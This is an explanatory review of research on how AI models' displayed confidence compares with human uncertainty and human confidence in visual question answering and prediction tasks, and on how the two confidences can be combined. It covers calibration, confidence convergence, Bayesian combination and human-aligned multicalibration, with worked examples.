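### Matching a model to correct answers or to people

Lan and colleagues compared these human answers with the probabilities from two models, LXMERT and BEiT3. BEiT3 was the most accurate model on this dataset at the time, but both models are now old and pick from a fixed list of answers.

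One of the measures was the total variation distance between the human distribution h and the model's distribution m:

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{a} \left| h(a) - m(a) \right|$$

The distance between the human and model distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the human distribution gives a third each to "green", "yellow" and "blue", and the model gives 0.96 to "green" and 0.02 to each of the others, the distance is 0.63.

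Lan and colleagues then adjusted the models by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score for every answer by the same number T before converting the scores into probabilities. The ranking of the answers doesn't change. A T below 1 increases the top probability, and a T above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly. With T = 0.6, for example, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. With T = 2, they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

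The researchers first chose the T that gave the lowest calibration error (ECE), then one that brought the probabilities closer to the human distribution.

| Model and adjustment | T | ECE | Distance from human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT3, unadjusted | 1 | 0.094 | 0.436 |
| BEiT3, adjusted to accuracy | 0.6 | 0.039 | 0.488 |
| BEiT3, adjusted to people | 2 | – | 0.340 |
| LXMERT, unadjusted | 1 | 0.066 | 0.448 |
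| LXMERT, adjusted to accuracy | 1.05 | 0.065 | 0.442 |
| LXMERT, adjusted to people | 2 | – | 0.354 |

BEiT3's accuracy was higher than its confidence, so calibrating it to accuracy made it more confident. But its probabilities were already more concentrated on one answer than the human distribution was, and the adjustment moved them further from it. LXMERT needed almost no adjustment, so its distance from the human distribution hardly changed.

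The two aims conflict whenever a question has several acceptable answers. Suppose four people say "green", three "yellow" and three "blue". Three matches are enough for full marks, so any of these answers would count as correct. A model that answers "green" should report 100% confidence if the score means the chance of being marked correct, but 40% if it means the share of people who would give that answer. Users who see "100%" may wrongly conclude that nobody would answer differently.

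In this study, however, an answer's weight in the human distribution is the average confidence of the people who gave it, divided by the sum of these averages for all the different answers. The number of people who gave the answer doesn't matter. In the paper's example, two people answer "blue and gray", one of them only half sure, and one person confidently answers "blue". The average confidence is 0.75 for "blue and gray" and 1 for "blue", which gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.36. If nine people were sure of "noon" and one was sure of "dawn", each answer would get half the weight.

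This makes the human distribution flatter than a count of people would, and so favours a high T. It may also help explain a result that surprised Lan and colleagues. BEiT3 was most accurate on questions with low human uncertainty (92.1%, compared with 75.9% on those with high uncertainty), but its probabilities were further from the human distribution on the low-uncertainty questions (0.455, compared with 0.416). The researchers attribute this to the models learning the majority answer and neglecting the others.

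Some evidence suggests that the mismatch isn't limited to these two models. *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that newer VLMs still failed to reproduce the distribution of human confidence after standard fine-tuning. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image classification models with human labels and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement.

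Singh and Pakrashi also emphasise that on 50.4% of the images in one dataset, all eight models agreed but people did not. That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because 51 people labelled each image and a single different label counted as disagreement. If each person made a careless error 1% of the time, about 40% of the images would have at least one careless error.

### How well self-confidence tracks accuracy

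The VQA labels don't show how well calibrated people are, because "maybe" has no fixed probability and the reference answers come from the same people. The experiments that most directly compare confidence with accuracy used tables of personal data instead of images.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 people each make 50 predictions about either income or reoffending. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before learning whether they were right. The researchers calculated each person's accuracy at each confidence level and found a within-person correlation of 0.48 between confidence and accuracy, so people were more often right when they felt surer. Alufaisan and colleagues call this fairly well calibrated, but their 1-to-5 scale can't measure calibration. Two-thirds of the participants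 had also seen a model's prediction before answering, so their ratings were not strictly self-confidence.

A person may know which of their answers are doubtful without knowing how accurate they are overall. When participants in the income experiment by Li and colleagues worked alone, the more accurate ones were only slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. An interface that gave more weight to confident users would therefore do little to favour the accurate ones.

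### Training people to judge their own confidence

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people use a model's advice better when their self-confidence is better calibrated. In all three of its studies, people predicted incomes from tables. In the first, 94 people made a prediction, saw the model's advice and then made a final decision. Those with higher calibration error over-relied on the advice more (a correlation of 0.34) and also under-relied on it more (0.40).

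These correlations don't show that poor calibration causes poor reliance. Ma and colleagues define over-reliance as the share of cases with wrong advice in which the final decision is wrong, even if the person's first answer was already wrong. Under-reliance is the share of cases with correct advice in which the final decision is wrong. People who are bad at the task will tend to score badly on both measures, and if they don't realise they are bad at it, they will also have a high calibration error.

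The second study left out the model and compared three interventions with a control group, using 241 people in all:

- **Think the Opposite:** before rating their confidence, participants named details that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason why they might be wrong.
- **Thinking in Bets:** participants could bet up to 10 coins on each answer, at 200 coins to the dollar.
- **Calibration Status Feedback:** participants answered 20 extra questions. After each one they saw the correct answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and at the end a chart compared their confidence with their accuracy.

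Thinking of the opposite and getting feedback both lowered the calibration error. Betting did not, perhaps because people could lose at most five cents on a question. All three interventions improved accuracy, but thinking of the opposite was more mentally demanding than the other conditions. The control group had the highest calibration error, yet its members rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than people in the thinking and feedback groups did. Users who feel that they know their limits may therefore still need help judging them.

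In the third study, Ma and colleagues gave 57 people the feedback training and compared them with 60 who had none. Everyone then received advice from a model that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. The trained group had a lower calibration error and, when they disagreed with the model, more often went with whichever side was more confident. They under-relied on the model less and had higher final accuracy, but over-reliance did not change measurably.

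It is unclear how much of this improvement came from better use of the advice. The trained participants' first answers were already right 78% of the time, more often than the model's, and the advice did not measurably raise their accuracy. They had practised on 20 extra questions with the correct answers provided, so they may have become better at the task itself. That alone would lower under-reliance as Ma and colleagues define it. The groups did not differ significantly on a stricter measure, accuracy on questions where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

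The trained group made fewer errors when the model's confidence was high on a correct answer or low on a wrong one, but more errors when the confidence was misleading, meaning low on a correct answer or high on a wrong one. Misleading cases occur even with a well-calibrated model. Ma and colleagues selected 20 questions for the task in their first study. The model's confidence averaged 60% on ten of them, and it got six right. Its confidence averaged 90% on the other ten, and it got nine right. Average confidence matched accuracy in both sets, but the model still had low confidence in six correct answers and high confidence in one wrong answer. Someone who always follows the more confident side may reject those six correct answers and accept the wrong one.

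### Self-confidence after seeing a model's scores

Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's displayed confidence changes people's self-confidence. They had 270 people each make 120 income predictions: 40 alone, 40 with a model, then 40 alone again. The model was right on 80% of its 40 questions, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. People working without it were right about 64% of the time.

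In the second stage, the model had one of three roles. It advised participants, who made the final decision; it acted as an equal partner, and the more confident side's answer became the decision; or it decided while participants only watched. In every role, participants gave their own answer and self-confidence before they saw the model's prediction for that question. In all three stages, half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right.

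The researchers averaged each person's self-confidence over a stage and measured how far it was from 80.4%. Compared with the first stage, this gap was 0.42 standard deviations smaller in the second stage and still 0.30 smaller in the third, although the model was gone by then. Li and colleagues call this drift "confidence alignment", but "confidence convergence" is a clearer name because "alignment" has other meanings in this field.

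Feedback weakened the effect. Without feedback, the gap was smaller than at the start by 0.53 standard deviations in the second stage and 0.41 in the third. With feedback, it was smaller by 0.32 in the second stage and not significantly smaller in the third, probably because feedback reminded people of their own accuracy, which for most of them was well below 80%. The model's role made no measurable difference, so convergence did not seem to depend on having to use the model's advice.

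When the model was an adviser, participants' average self-confidence differed from the model's average by 7.9 percentage points, but their average final confidence differed by only 3.0. They may have been responding to the model's agreement rather than copying its score. In 69% of cases the person had already chosen the same answer as the model, and agreement from a second source is a good reason to become more confident.

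### Other explanations for the drift

The experiment is evidence about people's general level of confidence, but comparing averages can't show whether they follow the model's confidence from case to case. Suppose the model displays 95% on one question and 65% on the next, while a person reports 65% and then 95%. Both average 80%, so the gap between the averages is zero, even though the person was least sure where the model was most sure. People also reported their self-confidence before seeing the model's score for the same question, so any influence must have come from scores they had seen earlier.

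It is also unclear how much the displayed scores contributed to the change. Every participant worked with the same model, and no comparison group had a less confident model or none at all. Most participants started below 80.4%, so anything that made them more confident, including practice, would also have brought them closer to the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that some people who started above the model became less confident, which a general rise can't explain. However, people's average confidence varies from one stage to the next anyway, and those who start unusually high often come down somewhat.

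The third stage offers better evidence for the model's influence. The gap grew slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations, after the model was removed, whereas an effect of practice should have continued. But each stage used different questions, and the researchers did not control their difficulty. Accuracy stayed about the same across the stages, but some questions may still have felt harder than others.

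Two other experiments had comparison groups that Li and colleagues lacked. In the first study by Ma and colleagues, some participants saw the model's confidence and others saw only its answers. The calibration of self-confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups. The experiment had only 20 questions and did not test specifically for convergence, so it is weak evidence against the effect. Alufaisan and colleagues found that people who saw a model's prediction without a confidence score were slightly more confident than people who saw no prediction. Those who saw the prediction rated their confidence afterwards, but the result suggests that a model can make people more confident without displaying a score.

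*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) nevertheless cites the experiment by Li and colleagues and a study of over-reliance as establishing "confidence transfer as a robust mechanism". That claim is too strong for an experiment with one model at one level of confidence. A better test would randomly assign people to models that give the same answers but display different levels of confidence, and include a group that sees no scores.

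To settle the question for VQA, such a test would also need to use images. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs of people doing perceptual tasks became more alike in confidence, and the effect lasted after they separated. A similar effect is plausible with visual questions, although someone who can plainly see the answer may pay less attention to how confident the model has been.

### When convergence improves calibration

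If a person's self-confidence changes but their accuracy doesn't, their calibration improves or worsens depending on how their initial confidence compared with their accuracy. The table uses made-up figures for a model with 80% confidence. The last two columns show the difference between a person's average confidence and their accuracy, a simpler measure than calibration error.

| Person | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Difference before | Difference after |
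|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, above the model | 64% | 90% | 86% | 26 points | 22 points |
| Overconfident, below the model | 64% | 72% | 76% | 8 points | 12 points |
| Underconfident, above the model | 90% | 86% | 83% | 4 points | 7 points |
| Underconfident, below the model, small change | 64% | 58% | 62% | 6 points | 2 points |
| Underconfident, below the model, large change | 64% | 58% | 74% | 6 points | 10 points |

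Convergence helps as long as it brings people's confidence closer to their own accuracy. In the last row, the person's confidence has moved so far past their accuracy that they are worse calibrated than before. An overconfident person who starts above the model can also go too far, if the model's confidence is lower than the person's accuracy.

In the second stage of the experiment by Li and colleagues, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the model, so moving closer to the model's confidence would make their calibration worse. Of the rest, 25 were overconfident and more confident than the model, and 44 were underconfident and less confident than it.

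Within the largest group, people whose confidence was closer to the model's had higher calibration errors, with a correlation of –0.80 between the gap and the error after controlling for accuracy. This is almost a matter of arithmetic, because if two people in that group are equally accurate, the one whose confidence is nearer to the model's 80.4% must be more overconfident. The correlation therefore shows who would be harmed by moving closer to the model's confidence, but not how much harm the model did.

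When the model was an adviser, participants with a higher calibration error showed more under-reliance and less over-reliance, and their final accuracy was lower. Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, arguing that people who are too sure of themselves reject advice whether it is right or wrong. If that is correct, a confident model could make people more confident in themselves and therefore less willing to follow it. This effect on people's confidence would also cause problems for any rule that combines the two confidences as if they were independent.

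The model in this experiment was almost perfectly calibrated, so showing users a well-calibrated score is not enough to keep their own confidence well calibrated. Someone who is right 64% of the time becomes overconfident if they adopt a confidence of 80%, even if 80% is accurate for the model. If the model's scores were much higher, like the 0.999 average that Erol found for a small VLM, almost nobody would be more confident than the model. Moving toward its score could then improve calibration only for people who had underestimated themselves, and a large enough move would make most of them overconfident too.

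## How two confidences should be combined

In the clock example, the person gave "afternoon" a 60% chance of being right and the model gave "noon" 85%. The simplest way to combine them is to take the more confident party's answer, but here that answer, "noon", is wrong. One failure doesn't discredit the rule, because every rule for uncertain questions sometimes fails. How often it succeeds depends on what the two numbers mean.

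### Taking the more confident answer

The rule compares the two numbers directly, so it needs 80% from the model to mean the same as 80% from the person. The small VLM that Erol tested is overconfident, with scores averaging 0.999, so the rule would choose its answer over almost anyone's, including that of a person who says 95% and is right 95% of the time. This can happen even when the model's confidence perfectly separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model that gives 99% to all its correct answers and 97% to all its wrong ones has a perfect AUROC, but the rule would still choose its wrong answers over that person's.

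People's confidence scales also differ from one another. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* cites several studies in which the same word or number stood for very different degrees of uncertainty in different people. *Does interaction matter?* tested the rule of taking the more confident answer on pairs of people doing a perceptual task. When the two were nearly equally reliable, the rule was as accurate as letting them interact. When their reliability differed, the rule was less accurate, because people who interacted also considered how credible the other's confidence was. But *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments in which pairs kept following confidence when it was misleading, and pairs did worse than one person alone.

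### The Bayesian rule for a yes-or-no question

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone looks at the image. The person then gives "yes" a probability of h and the model gives it b, and both are calibrated. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by how much more probable the evidence is if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". With even prior odds, the person's evidence contributes exactly the person's own odds, h/(1 − h), and the model's contributes b/(1 − b). If the two pieces of evidence are independent once the correct answer is fixed, their contributions multiply:

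$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid h, b)}{P(\text{no} \mid h, b)} = \frac{h}{1-h} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

Suppose the person is 70% sure of "yes" and the model is 80% sure of "no", so h = 0.7 and b = 0.2. The combined odds of "yes" are 0.7/0.3 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.58, so the probability of "no" is 1/(1 + 0.58), or 0.63.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose there are 100 questions whose answer is "yes" and 100 whose answer is "no". The person is always 70% sure and the model is always 80% sure. The person says "yes" while the model says "no" on 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14 of the first hundred and 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 of the second. The model is therefore right in 24 of these 38 disagreements, or 63%.

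On a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, the Bayesian rule always chooses the more confident party's answer, but it also calculates a combined confidence. If a person is 70% confident in one answer and the model is 80% confident in the other, the rule chooses the model's answer with 63% confidence. If both choose the same answer at those confidence levels, the combined confidence is 90%, higher than either.

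When the prior odds are uneven, both numbers already include the prior, so multiplying them counts it twice, and the rule has to divide by the prior odds once. If "yes" were the correct answer to 80% of such questions, the prior odds would be 4, and the probability of "no" in the first example would rise from 63% to 87%. The person's 70% would then be lower than the 80% they could have given without looking at the image, so what they saw must have counted against "yes".

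### Four options

When several options are equally likely beforehand, the rule multiplies the two probabilities for each option and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result depends on the options that neither the person nor the model chose. In both made-up cases below, the person is 70% sure of "afternoon" and the model is 80% sure of "noon".

| Case | Source | Morning | Noon | Afternoon | Dawn |
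|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder split evenly | Person | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| | Model | 6.7% | 80% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| | Combined | 5% | 57% | 33% | 5% |
| Remainder split unevenly | Person | 25% | 2% | 70% | 3% |
| | Model | 1% | 80% | 18% | 1% |
| | Combined | 2% | 11% | 87% | 0.2% |

In the second case, the person has seen something that almost rules out noon, while the model gives afternoon a substantial probability, so the answer held with less confidence wins clearly. An answer that neither ranked first can also win. If the person gives 50% to "afternoon" and 45% to "morning", the model gives 50% to "noon" and 45% to "morning", and each splits the remaining 5% evenly among the other answers, the combined probability of "morning" is 89%.

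An interface that shows only "noon, 80%" leaves out the model's other probabilities, which distinguish these cases, and a person who reports only "afternoon, 70%" leaves out their own. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) develops methods that need only the person's chosen label and the model's full set of probabilities. The methods use a confusion matrix, which records how often people choose each label for each correct answer. Suppose people say "afternoon" for 80% of afternoon photographs, 30% of noon photographs and 5% of the others. If the model gives 60% to "noon", 30% to "afternoon" and 5% to each of the others, and a person answers "afternoon", the method multiplies these probabilities by 0.30, 0.80 and 0.05 respectively. After rescaling, "afternoon" has 56% and "noon" 42%. Estimating the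 confusion matrix requires first collecting people's answers to questions with known solutions.

### When the same images are hard for both

The multiplication assumes that, for a given correct answer, the person's mistakes are independent of the model's. This assumption often fails for visual questions. For example, the person and the model may both misread the label in the blurred photograph of the bottle as the same word.

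The table shows three imaginary pairs, each answering 100 yes-or-no questions. Every person and every model is right on 80 of them and always reports 80% confidence.

| How errors occur | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Share right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94% |
| Both guess on the same 40 hard images | 70 | 10 | 20 | 88% |
| Always on the same images | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |

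The Bayesian rule gives 94% for all three pairs. In the last pair, the model's agreement adds no information, so a user would be wrong to become more confident because of it. Every person and model here is perfectly calibrated, so telling the pairs apart requires data on how the person and model in each pair do on the same questions, not just their individual records.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) combines the judgments of people and language models. It names two conditions for complementarity: calibrated confidence, and errors that differ between team members. The paper's "calibration" is closer to discrimination. Confidence convergence can add to the dependence between the two parties' confidences.

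### Pairs of people with unequal ability

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied pairs of people doing a simple visual task. According to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, both people saw two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display had six striped patches, and in one display a single patch had stronger contrast. Each person separately said which display had that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer.

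Performance in this task is the slope s of a curve that relates the difference in contrast to how often someone chooses a given display. A steeper curve means that the person can detect smaller differences. The researchers modelled the discussion as follows. Each person perceives the true difference plus random noise, and the slope is inversely proportional to the size of that noise. Each tells the other how large the perceived difference is compared with their own noise, which serves as their confidence. The pair adds these two values and picks the display that the sum favours. The effect of the true contrast on the sum is proportional to s₁ + s₂, while the two independent noises add up to √2 times the noise of one. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* gives the resulting slope for the pair:

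$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The pair beats its better member if this is greater than the larger slope, which requires

$$\frac{s_{\min}}{s_{\max}} > \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$$

A pair with slopes of 1 and 0.8 should reach a joint slope of 1.27. A pair with slopes of 1 and 0.3 should reach only 0.92, so the better person would do better alone. The results in *Optimally interacting minds* fitted this pattern. Two people of nearly equal sensitivity did better together than the better one did alone, even without feedback on their decisions, provided they could talk freely. When their sensitivities were very different, the pair did worse than its better member.

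The loss comes from how the pair combines its information, because adding a weak source with the right weight never lowers accuracy. If the pair weighted each person's perceived difference by its reliability, its slope would be √(s₁² + s₂²), or 1.04 for slopes of 1 and 0.3. A perceived difference of twice a person's own noise is weaker evidence when that person is less sensitive, but the pair in the model treats it as equally strong from both people. Calibrated probabilities would correct for this, because the less sensitive person would report a lower number for the same feeling of certainty.

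Later evidence supports the formula less clearly. In *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency*, the benefit rose slightly with the similarity of the two people, but not significantly. However, every pair had a ratio above 0.6, so the experiment did not test the range in which the formula predicts a loss. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* treats the formula as an upper bound. Pairs who could share their confidence without words came closer to that bound than pairs who could not communicate, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their gain over the better member.

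The formula also assumes that the two people's noise is independent. If their noise has a correlation of ρ, the same calculation gives a slope of (s₁ + s₂)/√(2(1 + ρ)), and the ratio that the pair must exceed rises from 0.41 to √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1. This ratio is 0.73 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.90 at a correlation of 0.8. A partner who makes similar mistakes therefore has to be almost as good as the better member to help under this way of combining.

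Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, reached a similar conclusion about people and machines that classified the same images. Their Bayesian model combines different types of confidence score, so a person's rough rating and a machine's probability don't need to be on the same scale. The combination could do better than either people or machines even when one was more accurate, as long as the gap in accuracy stayed within a limit that depended on the correlation between human and machine confidence scores. Including people's confidence ratings also improved the combined predictions. This study is the closest of these to VQA, but its task had a fixed list of labels, and a statistical model combined the judgments after the people had finished.

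### A calibrated score that misleads every user

Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions about images, each with 80% confidence. A person is unsure about 50 of them, and the model is right on 49 of these. The person is sure of an answer on the other 50, and the model is right on 31. The model is right on 80 of the 100 questions, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. But 80% is too low when the person is unsure, because the model is right on 98% of those questions, and too high when the person is sure, because it is right on only 62% of those.

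The errors affect decisions. A user who accepts only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right would accept all 100, including the 50 with a chance of 62%. A user who insists on 90% would reject them all, including the 50 with a chance of 98%. Both users have read the score correctly, and it is accurate on average, but the average doesn't match the chance of being right in either group of 50.

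Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that a calibrated score can make the best decisions impossible for a reasonable user. They assume that such a user is monotone, meaning that if they say "yes" at certain levels of their own and the model's confidence in "yes", they also say "yes" when either number is higher and everything else is the same. The table illustrates their proof with made-up numbers. The cells with numbers are equally common, and each gives the share of its questions whose answer is "yes".

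| Person's confidence in "yes" | Model 40% | Model 50% | Model 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | – | – |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | – |
| 60% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Every column averages to the model's stated confidence and every row to the person's, so both are perfectly calibrated. The best policy is to answer "yes" in the three cells with 80% and "no" in the three with 20%, which is right 80% of the time. A person who is 60% confident would then have to answer "yes" when the model's confidence is 40%, "no" when it is 50% and "yes" again when it is 80%. A monotone user can't do this. Their best policy is to answer "yes" throughout the bottom row and in the middle cell, which is right 70% of the time.

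The theorem is that infinitely many such cases exist, even when higher confidence from the person never means a lower chance of "yes". It doesn't establish how common they are. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also show that the problem can remain when the model's score is the best possible estimate from the information it has, because the person may know something the model doesn't.

In the table's bottom middle cell, the Bayesian rule would combine 60% and 50% into 60%, but the true share is 20%. The combined probability under that rule always rises with both confidences, so a monotone user can follow it. The problem in the table therefore can't occur when calibrated confidences rest on independent evidence, only when the errors depend on each other.

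### Human-alignment and multicalibration

Human-alignment is the property that rules out such tables. Let Y = 1 mean that "yes" is correct, let h be the person's confidence in "yes" before seeing the model's score, and let b be the model's confidence in "yes". S_h is the set of cases in which the person's confidence is h. A score is α-aligned if every S_h has a subset S̃_h, containing at least a share 1 − α/2 of its cases, such that for all b′ ≤ b″ and h′ ≤ h″:

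$$P(Y=1 \mid b', \tilde{S}_{h'}) - P(Y=1 \mid b'', \tilde{S}_{h''}) \le \alpha$$

If neither confidence goes down, the chance of "yes" can fall by at most α, except in a small share of cases that the definition excludes. When α = 0, it cannot fall at all, and the alignment is perfect.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that with an α-aligned score, some monotone policy always comes close to the best possible one. If u(t, y) is the value of decision t when the correct answer is y, the loss is at most

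$$\alpha \left[ u(1,1) - u(0,1) + \tfrac{3}{2}\bigl(u(0,0) - u(1,0)\bigr) \right]$$

When a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this bound is 2.5α, so a monotone user loses at most five percentage points of accuracy with a score that has α = 0.02. The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists, but the user still has to find it.

Multicalibration is a way to get an aligned score. The idea comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where a score should be accurate for each group of people, not only on average. A score is α-calibrated on a set of cases S if some subset S′ containing at least a fraction 1 − α of S satisfies |P(Y = 1 | b, S′) − b| ≤ α for every score value b. It is α-multicalibrated on a collection of sets if it is α-calibrated on each of them. Here the sets are the S_h, so the score must be calibrated separately at every level of the person's confidence.

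A score that is α/2-multicalibrated on these sets is also α-aligned, because within each retained subset the chance of "yes" differs from the displayed score by at most α/2. If b′ ≤ b″, the chance at b′ is at most b′ + α/2 ≤ b″ + α/2, and the chance at b″ is at least b″ − α/2. The chance at b′ therefore exceeds the chance at b″ by at most α, whatever the person's confidence in the two cases.

Multicalibration is a stricter condition than alignment. In the example with 100 questions, the score of 80% isn't multicalibrated, because the chance of "yes" is 98% in one group and 62% in the other. Whether it is also misaligned depends on which answer the sure person favours. If they are sure of "yes", the chance of "yes" falls from 98% to 62% as their confidence in it rises, which violates alignment. If they are sure of "no", the chance of "yes" rises with their confidence in it, from 62% to 98%,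 so alignment isn't violated between these groups.

To multicalibrate the score, the system would display 98% when the person is unsure and 62% when the person is sure. It needs to know the person's confidence to do this, so people have to answer before they see the score. If a perfectly multicalibrated score is 62%, then "yes" has a 62% chance of being correct given both the model's information and the person's stated confidence. A user who then weighs that 62% against their own confidence counts their confidence twice.

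Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in existing data from 471 people on four tasks, each with two possible answers. Two tasks used images (the period of a painting, and the American city in a picture), one used text and one used tables of personal data. People with the model beat the model alone only on the cities, where there was a single violation of alignment. On the paintings, people had an AUROC of 0.73 alone and 0.82 with the model, but the model alone had 0.87. The tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers say they can't tell from this comparison whether better alignment would improve decisions on the same task.

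### The card-game experiment

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this on one task, an online card game with 703 participants. About 100 people played in each of four groups, and the other 302 supplied data for multicalibration. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, stated their confidence that the drawn card was red and guessed its colour. They then saw the model's confidence that the card was red and could revise both answers. Each correct final guess won a point worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

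The model's score was calibrated by design. For each score there were two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the score implied and one with fewer by the same number. The researchers controlled the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. For the first group, the selection pulled the visible share of red towards the model's score. If the pile had more red than the score implied, participants tended to see a smaller share of red than the pile contained, so at the same model score they were less confident in red when red was more likely. For the second group, the selection pulled the visible share away from the score, and for the third it was unbiased. The fourth group had the same selection method as the first, but with multicalibrated scores.

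The maximum alignment error in the table is the largest drop in the chance of red from one combination of confidences to another in which neither confidence is lower. The average error is the mean of these drops over all the pairs of combinations that the researchers compared. The figures come from the version of the study in which Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also report calibration.

| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error | Average alignment error | ECE |
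|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the score | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the score | 0.20 | 0.0069 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards the score, multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.033 |

The worst-aligned group had a lower calibration error than the two better-aligned groups without multicalibration, so a developer choosing among these three by calibration error would have picked the worst-aligned one.

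The researchers counted a guess as optimal if it matched the majority colour of the whole pile. Participants whose first guess was not optimal switched to the optimal colour more often in both better aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points. Those whose first guess was already optimal kept it one or two points less often in these groups. Multicalibration raised the rate of optimal final guesses by about two points in both cases. The evidence for this increase was very strong when the first guess was optimal (odds of more than 100 to 1) but weak when it was not (2.6 to 1).

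The 15-point difference is hard to attribute to alignment alone. The three groups saw differently selected cards, so their own evidence differed, as well as its relation to the model's score. Wrong first guesses also arose in different kinds of rounds in each group, so comparing only rounds with the same kind of first guess doesn't remove this difference. Multicalibration is the cleaner test because it changed the scores without changing the selection of cards. It reduced the average alignment error to about a third of its original value, but the gain was only two points.

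The theorem doesn't explain the larger difference either. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well the best monotone policy would have done in each group, and the results were almost the same. A monotone user in the worst aligned group therefore had a good policy available, but people in that group may have done worse because it was harder to discover.

### Learning when to follow the model

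Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, examined how fast a decision-maker can find the best policy by trial and error. They measure this by regret, the total value lost over T decisions compared with always following the best policy. Without any assumption about alignment, a learner has to find out what to do for each combination of the two confidences. With |H| levels of human confidence and |B| levels of model confidence, every learning method faces some problem on which its expected regret grows at least in proportion to

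$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot |B| \cdot T}$$

Under perfect alignment, the chance of "yes" rises with the model's score at each level of human confidence. The best policy is then to say "yes" whenever the score is above a threshold, with one threshold for each level of human confidence. Every outcome gives information about all the possible thresholds at that level, and the expected regret grows no faster than

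$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot T \log T}$$

The second expression does not depend on the number of model scores, so quadrupling that number doubles the first expression but leaves the second unchanged. With four levels of human confidence and ten model scores, the learner needs four thresholds instead of 40 separate decisions. If the number of human confidence levels is small enough relative to the number of decisions, the bound does not depend on |H| either.

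The researchers tested this by replaying the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. An algorithm made the decisions, with the human confidences from the data as input. Methods that looked for thresholds had less regret than one that learned each combination separately, except on the income predictions from tables. Alignment was imperfect everywhere, but in the other data the chance of "yes" mostly rose with the model's score at each level of human confidence, which was enough for the threshold methods to do better. The result supports a claim about how much there is to learn, but the replay didn't test how quickly people learn it.

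The learner in this theory also finds out the correct answer after every decision. Someone who uses a VLM to identify a drink may find out by tasting it, but many users never learn whether an answer was right. The researchers leave learning from partial feedback to future work.

### From yes or no to open-ended answers

The multiplication rule extends to any fixed list of options of which exactly one is correct. Open-ended visual questions have no such list, so someone has to merge different wordings of the same answer before multiplying. More than one answer can also be correct. If "green" and "yellow" both count as correct, and a person is certain of one while the model is certain of the other, the rule would treat the two answers as contradictory and give both a probability of zero.

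Human-alignment and multicalibration cover only binary outcomes and binary decisions. A developer can make an open-ended question binary by asking whether the model's answer is correct. If the model answers "noon", Y = 1 means that "noon" is right, b is the model's confidence in "noon", and the user either accepts or rejects it. The person's h is then their confidence in the model's answer before they see its score, so the interface has to show "noon" and collect h before it displays the model's 85%. Self-confidence, the person's confidence in their own answer, can't replace h, because someone who is 60% sure of "afternoon" will think the model's answer is much more likely to be right if it is also "afternoon" than if it is "noon". Multicalibrating on self-confidence would at least require separate groups for agreement and disagreement.

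The theorems also assume that the value of a decision depends only on that decision and on whether "yes" is correct. But when a user rejects the model's answer "noon", the outcome also depends on what they answer instead. Rejecting a wrong answer is worth more to someone who knows that it is afternoon than to someone who would guess "morning", so the best threshold for accepting the model's answer depends on how good the user's alternative is. The guarantees carry over fully only where rejecting leads to the same next step for everyone, such as taking another photograph or asking a colleague.

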